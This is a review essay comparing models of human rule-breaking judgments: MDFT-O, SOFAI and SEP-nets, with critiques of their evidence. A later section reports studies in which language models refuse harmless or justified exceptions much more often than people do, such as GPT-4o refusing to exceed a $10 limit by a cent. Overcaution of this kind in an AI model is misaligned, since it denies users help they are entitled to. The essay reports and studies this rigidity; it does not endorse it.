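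MDFT-O can represent people who weigh speed and safety differently, but it has no thresholds, so even a small difference in safety always shifts its preferences a little. Some of these participants would have ignored such a difference. Keswani and colleagues conclude that models of moral choice should be individual, and that surveys which record only the final choice miss much of the reasoning. The road survey recorded only choices, and its authors report a single set of weights for everyone. A pooled weight of 0.8 could come from a population that broadly agrees or from a cautious majority and a reckless minority, and a warning system would need to distinguish between the two.

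### What pooling decides

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate two tasks that such a pooled weight mixes together. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on one decision, such as speed and safety, while social aggregation combines the judgments of different people. They argue that designers often use social aggregation to avoid moral aggregation, by having the machine follow what people collectively prefer when nobody can agree on the right theory. In their view this only shifts the moral choices, because somebody must still decide who has a say, how to collect their views and which procedure combines them.

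The road survey involved all of these choices. The respondents were Mechanical Turk workers, and each answer counted equally. The procedure is equivalent to picking a random respondent at each square and following that person's answer. Taking the majority's road at every square would have been just as easy and would have produced a different model of human behaviour.

Here too the 2022 authors could answer that they only describe behaviour, while Baum and Slavkovik are concerned with what machines ought to do. That answer is fair for the survey but less convincing for the warning system the 2022 authors hope for, because a warning based on the pooled model would compare each driver with a composite of many people, not a real traveller. Baum and Slavkovik also argue that a personal device may properly follow its own user's values, so averaging over many users would violate that person's autonomy.

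Rahgooy and Venable's fitting method was designed to recover a model from one person's choices, so it could be applied to each respondent separately. Each set of questions yielded nine answers from one person. That would give only a crude estimate of how the person weighs rules against goals, but a longer survey could give a better one.

### MDFT as the slow half of SOFAI

All six authors also worked on SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", a larger system that includes MDFT as a component. It borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In the version that Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) describe in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, a fast solver proposes each move from past experience and gives a confidence level. A metacognitive module then accepts the move or calls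 the slow solver, which is MDFT. The module first checks whether the system has too little experience of the square, the trip is going worse than usual, or the fast solver's confidence is too low. If any of these is true, it compares the expected gain in reward from using MDFT with the time this would take.

Ganapini and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 trajectories on each of ten random grids, with nearly the same penalties as before. At first SOFAI relied mostly on MDFT. After about 450 trajectories it used the fast solver more often, because it had stored enough good moves to copy, most of them made by MDFT. Overall, SOFAI was faster than MDFT alone and got a higher reward.

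The preprint's evidence that SOFAI is "human-like" is circular. Its standard of human behaviour is a set of trajectories that MDFT generated, and the comparison included no choices made by people. SOFAI came closer to these trajectories than the fast solver did on its own, but this was almost inevitable because SOFAI calls MDFT for many of its moves and learns from the results.

The 2025 version, *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, drops that standard. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues instead look for three abilities that people have: learning a skill until it becomes automatic, adapting to one's own strengths, and taking more care when the stakes are high. They again used ten grids, now with 500 trajectories each. When the fast solver always took the move with the best past record, SOFAI came to use it more than MDFT after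 about 150 trajectories. When the fast solver moved at random, SOFAI continued to use mostly MDFT.

These resemblances are broad, and the designers built some of them in. To test for care, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues raised a "risk aversion" setting from 0 to 1, and violations fell from 1.75 to 0.94 per trajectory. Raising that setting makes the module stricter about trusting the fast solver and increases the penalties in its calculations. The drop therefore shows that the setting works, but it gives little evidence about whether people become careful in the same way.

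Each simulated agent in the 2022 survey kept the same attention weights for the whole trip, but in the 2025 system the weight on speed depends on how the length of the current trip compares with the average for trips that reach the same square. An agent's readiness to break a rule can therefore vary with its progress, as a late driver's might, which brings the model closer to the emergency that started the project. The designers chose the formula for this weight themselves and did not fit it to the survey or to any other human data.

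Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) presented the same grid results to a wider audience in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. These are the averages per trajectory with the fast solver that does not move at random:

| | Moves | Reward | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 21.6 | −622 | 26 |
| MDFT alone | 11.5 | −208 | 236 |
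| SOFAI | 16.3 | −156 | 100 |

On average, SOFAI earned the best reward, but MDFT alone took shorter paths and the fast solver alone needed less time. These averages don't support the article's statement, made at one point, that SOFAI beats both solvers on every criterion. SOFAI's paths became shorter than MDFT's when the fast solver made a quarter of its moves at random, which kept it from getting stuck in loops. The article also covers a second version of SOFAI, for planning problems, which uses a language model as the fast solver and does not include MDFT.

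Fabiano and colleagues write that MDFT "has been shown to generate human-like decisions", and cite the 2022 paper among their evidence. That claim is broader than the paper's road survey can support. Also, if MDFT's trajectories represent human behaviour, as the preprint assumed, then SOFAI becomes less human wherever it improves on them. In one set of 2025 runs, MDFT alone broke 2.6 rules per trajectory in about 10 moves, while SOFAI broke 0.4 in about 44, and few people would take four times as many steps to avoid two violations.

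## A separate study of when people accept rule-breaking

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) is easy to confuse with "Making Human-Like Moral Decisions". Loreggia, Mattei and Rossi worked on both papers, but Venable did not work on this one. Its other six authors are Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine, Iyad Rahwan, Kartik Talamadupula, Joshua Tenenbaum and Max Kleiman-Weiner.

In the AIES paper, breaking a rule carries a preset penalty, and the agent never considers whether the situation justifies breaking it. Awad and colleagues asked people when breaking a rule is justified, using the familiar rule against cutting in line.

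### Fast rules and slow exceptions

Awad and colleagues propose a variant of the dual-process account of moral judgment, which applies Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking to ethics. In the dual-process account, people follow rules when they think fast, and psychologists have mostly treated slow thinking as weighing good and bad consequences. In the variant, people also use slow thinking to decide when to override a rule, which they can do in two ways.

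One way to judge whether breaking a rule is acceptable is to weigh the outcomes. There is a rule against shoving people, but it is fine to shove somebody out of the path of a train. Another way is to ask what people would agree to. Taking coffee from a colleague's desk breaks the rule against stealing, but it may be acceptable if the colleague would consent. The study tests a form of this second kind of reasoning called universalization, in which a person asks, "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" If things would go well in that case, the act is permissible, because the person is not claiming a privilege that others could not also have.

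Universalization can distinguish between actions that cause the same direct harm. A diner who goes to the front for a glass of tap water may delay the line as long as one who goes to the front to buy a soda, but most people would presumably mind the soda more. The line exists for people who want to buy things, and if all of them could skip it, there would be no line.

### Twenty-five reasons to cut in line

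In 2020 the researchers recruited 407 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each person to scenarios set in a deli (12), a single-occupancy bathroom (7) or an airport security line (6). In one deli scenario, five people are waiting to order sandwiches from the only cashier, and a customer who has dropped his spoon wants another. Is it OK for him to ask for one without waiting? Participants answered yes or no.

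Participants also rated how each scenario would affect the first, middle and last person in line, the whole line together and the person cutting, each on a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). They judged how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line, a measure of universalization, and estimated how likely the situation was to arise on a given day.

Acceptance varied gradually across the scenarios. The results chart appears to list them from most to least accepted. Of the twelve deli cases, a diabetic who urgently needs sugar comes first, the dropped spoon fourth, the tap water eighth, the soda eleventh, and a customer who simply wants a sandwich last.

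Awad and colleagues considered whether people were following a slightly longer rule, that you may cut the line if you do not want the main service it provides. That rule would allow cutting for a spoon but not for a sandwich, but it gets other cases wrong. The diabetic wants the main service but ranks first in acceptability, while a customer with questions about next week's catering order does not want it and ranks tenth.

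They also take the graded acceptance as a sign that people were not applying a simple rule. That inference is weaker because the responses are pooled, as in the road survey, so 60% acceptance could mean that 60% of people were certain the rule-breaking was fine. The cases of the diabetic and the catering customer are better evidence because they count against a particular rule.

Half the participants gave their ratings before their judgments and half afterwards, and the researchers detected no effect of the order in any scenario. They conjecture that people had already made the evaluation in their heads when they judged. That may be right, but the samples were small. If the groups were equal, about 50 people saw each scenario in each order, so the test could miss a shift of 20 percentage points about half the time.

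Universalization correlated more strongly with the judgments than any other rating did. The worse people thought things would go if everyone did the same, the less likely they were to accept the cutting. (The reported correlations are negative. With the scale as described they should be positive, so the researchers presumably reversed one of the codings.) This fits the theory, but the same people supplied both answers, and someone who already disapproves of an act may well predict that it would be a disaster if everyone did it. The question was also about how much better or worse off people would be, so someone who cares only about the consequences of general policies, and not at all about agreement, would answer it the same way.

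Oddly, the rated benefit to the person cutting had no detectable influence on the judgments, and Awad and colleagues conclude that participants generally thought only about the burden on others. Yet participants were most willing to let the diabetic cut at the deli and somebody about to vomit cut at the bathroom, surely because of their need. The tests seem to have compared people who rated the same scenario differently, and a need that nearly everyone recognizes would not show up in such a comparison.

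### From a CP-net to a SEP-net

A CP-net, the graph of conditional preferences from the group's earlier work, can express "at the airport, I prefer that nobody cuts". It has no separate place for the estimates that lead to a preference. Awad and colleagues therefore extended it to a SEP-net, which has three kinds of variable:

- Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the location and the reason for cutting. Nobody has a preference over them, because the person judging cannot change them.
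- Evaluation variables hold the person's estimates, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be.
- Preference variables hold the verdict, which here is whether cutting is acceptable.

Scenario variables can influence evaluations, and both can influence the verdict. An arrow straight from the scenario to the verdict represents fast thinking, such as rejecting the rule-breaking simply because it happens in an airport. A path through the evaluations represents slow thinking.

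The researchers used statistical tests to decide which arrows to draw. Judgments at the airport differed clearly from those at the deli and the bathroom, so they drew an arrow from location to verdict and read it as a sign of fast thinking. But the reasons for cutting in line also differed between locations, such as a dropped spoon at the deli and a flight in 20 minutes at the airport, so the comparison doesn't show whether people were reacting to the airport or to the scenarios set there. The paper reports no response times, so calling the thinking "fast" or "slow" is an interpretation of the arrows.

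Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in a conference summary with the same title as the preprint, report a prediction test that was not in the preprint but appeared in the 2024 version in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. The task was to predict one person's yes-or-no judgement from the location, the reason and that person's own ratings. For each rating, the simpler of two SEP-nets looks up how most people in the training data who gave a similar rating to the same scenario judged it. It counts each result as one vote and predicts the majority answer.

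The SEP-net was right 78.7% of the time. According to the summary's abstract, it "outperforms standard machine learning methods". That is true of three of the four methods it was compared with, but the fourth, a widely used method called XGBoost, also scored 78.7%. The SEP-net did slightly better than XGBoost on a second measure, though the difference was far smaller than the variation between test runs. It also trained faster, in 22 milliseconds against 109. Its main advantage is that a person can see why it gave an answer.

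The preprint lacks a more basic comparison, with a model that ignores the ratings and always gives the most common answer for each scenario. Such a model might do nearly as well, and without its score nobody can tell how much the evaluation variables contribute. The SEP-net was also trained and tested on the same 25 scenarios. The preprint opens with people's ability to judge cases they have never seen, but the fitted SEP-net has no entry for a reason outside those 25.

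### The drive to the hospital in both models

Suppose a driver with a dying passenger is deciding whether to speed. MDFT-O, the AIES paper's agent, needs to be given a penalty for speeding and a pair of attention weights. With the weights fitted to the road survey, it would drive the same way whether or not the passenger was dying, because its inputs don't represent the passenger. A designer could add the emergency by hand, for example by raising the penalty for a move from 4 points to 60. Breaking one rule to save one move would then improve the agent's score even under the constrained policy, because the penalty for a violation is only 50. But the designer would have decided that the emergency justifies an exception, and the agent would only be carrying out that decision.

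A SEP-net can represent the reason. Its scenario variables would include the heart attack and the empty road, and its evaluation variables would include the danger to other drivers and what would happen if everyone with a dying passenger did the same. Such emergencies are rare, so the effect of everyone doing the same might be small, and the net could classify speeding as acceptable. It would not determine which route to take or whether to run the red light two streets later. Awad and colleagues planned to convert their data into preferences that planning software could use, which would be a first step toward guiding those choices.

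The SEP-net needs inputs set in advance too. Someone would have to survey people about speeding, and the tested version also needs the individual's own ratings, which a warning system in a car would not have. MDFT-O predicts what people do, while the SEP-net predicts what they find acceptable, and plenty of drivers speed while believing they shouldn't. A warning system would need both predictions. A SEP-net's output could perhaps adjust MDFT-O's penalties, but neither paper combines the models this way.

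### Whether language models make exceptions as people do

Much of the recent work on exceptions concerns language models, which companies increasingly use to apply policies to customers. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave ten scenarios to 303 people and 13 models, and varied how badly each request broke the policy. In one scenario, which is close to the hospital case, a driver is at a red light and somebody has fainted on the sidewalk ahead. Of the people asked, 83.3% said they would drive through. In another, 92.3% said they would buy flour for $10.01 when a friend had set a limit of $10.

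The models mostly refused exceptions, however small. Across 60 combinations of scenario and severity, OpenAI's models were significantly stricter than people in all 60, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. Asking a model to reason as a consequentialist hardly helped. GPT-4o declined to buy the flour because an extra cent might upset the friend.

Training on human answers helped much more. GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points before training, 29.3 after training on yes-or-no answers alone, and 15.9 after training on 50 written explanations per scenario. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash don't support this, since yes-or-no answers alone brought it closer to people than explanations did (16.2 points against 21.9). More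 strikingly, Gemini models trained on explanations for one scenario came within 15.8 points of people on the other nine.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but later models were also rigid. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested models including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on requests for help breaking rules that were unjust, illegitimate, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception. The models declined 75.4% of the time. For justified exceptions, where the rule is sound but the user has a compelling reason to break it, they helped only 22.7% of the time. They often discussed the reason but still declined.

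Some of that caution arose because many requests called for information that could be dangerous in itself. Without those requests, the refusal rate fell to 59.6%. Pattison and colleagues also had no human comparison group, and declining to help with an act is different from judging it wrong. A locksmith, for example, may think you are entitled to enter your flat but still want to see identification before helping.

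Other evidence suggests that models are not simply rigid. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that adding context to a dilemma moved most models towards breaking the rule. The shift was large for breaking promises and close to zero for cheating when the added context concerned consequences. Models may differ from people partly in how sharply they choose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier findings that large models lean the same way as people on dilemmas about self-driving cars but have almost deterministic preferences where human answers are graded. Such a model could agree with the majority about every customer in the deli and still misrepresent how divided people are.

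Levine and Tenenbaum, two of the line-cutting study's authors, have since helped to turn its theory into a proposal for AI. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat rules as stored agreements, which are cheap to apply and usually good enough. In an unusual case, an agent should spend more effort and simulate what the affected people would agree to. Universalization is one shortcut between these extremes. Formally, the agent picks the method $m$ that maximizes

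$$E\left[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\right]$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains from it, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. Suppose following the rule costs nothing and gives two people gains of 2 each, for a product of 4. If a simulated bargain would give them 3 and 4, the product is 12, and the bargain is worth simulating as long as it costs less than 8. The formula leaves open how to measure computing costs on the same scale as a product of people's gains.

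In an experiment with 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, models told to follow rules did well on ordinary cases and poorly on those where breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but wrote the most text, and models told to choose a method first fell in between. An answer counted as right if it matched the label the researchers had assigned by asking what such a bargain would produce. The experiment shows that models can follow the bargaining procedure and that doing so takes more text, but it doesn't show that people would accept the results.

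### Matching verdicts and moral competence

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) that agreement with people is a poor test of moral competence. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with some reference answer. Lazar also co-wrote *Blind Refusal* and the contractualist proposal, so the three are not independent sources.

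Their first complaint is that the test cases come with the relevant facts already picked out. A vignette about a diabetic who urgently needs sugar states the fact that matters, whereas an agent in a real deli would have to notice it. They estimate that picking out such facts is 99% of the work the model would otherwise have to do. The same problem applies to the road survey, which reduced each road to two scores.

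Their second complaint is that reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions, so a crowd's answer is not the truth, and combining many people's answers can produce contradictory verdicts. They would rather ask whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it can justify them and treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable.

Agreement can also be shallow. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four older models matched human ratings on 30 familiar scenarios but no longer matched them after small changes in wording. People thought it much worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally.

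Verdicts can still test how well a model predicts people's judgments. The line-cutting study is presented as a study of what people think is right, and for that purpose a model should match what they say, ideally including how often they disagree. The objection applies once somebody uses such a model to advise people or act for them. Even then, acceptance rates could help define the reasonable range that Snoswell and colleagues have in mind. If a third of people would let the catering customer through, a model that gave the same verdict with a good reason should not lose marks.
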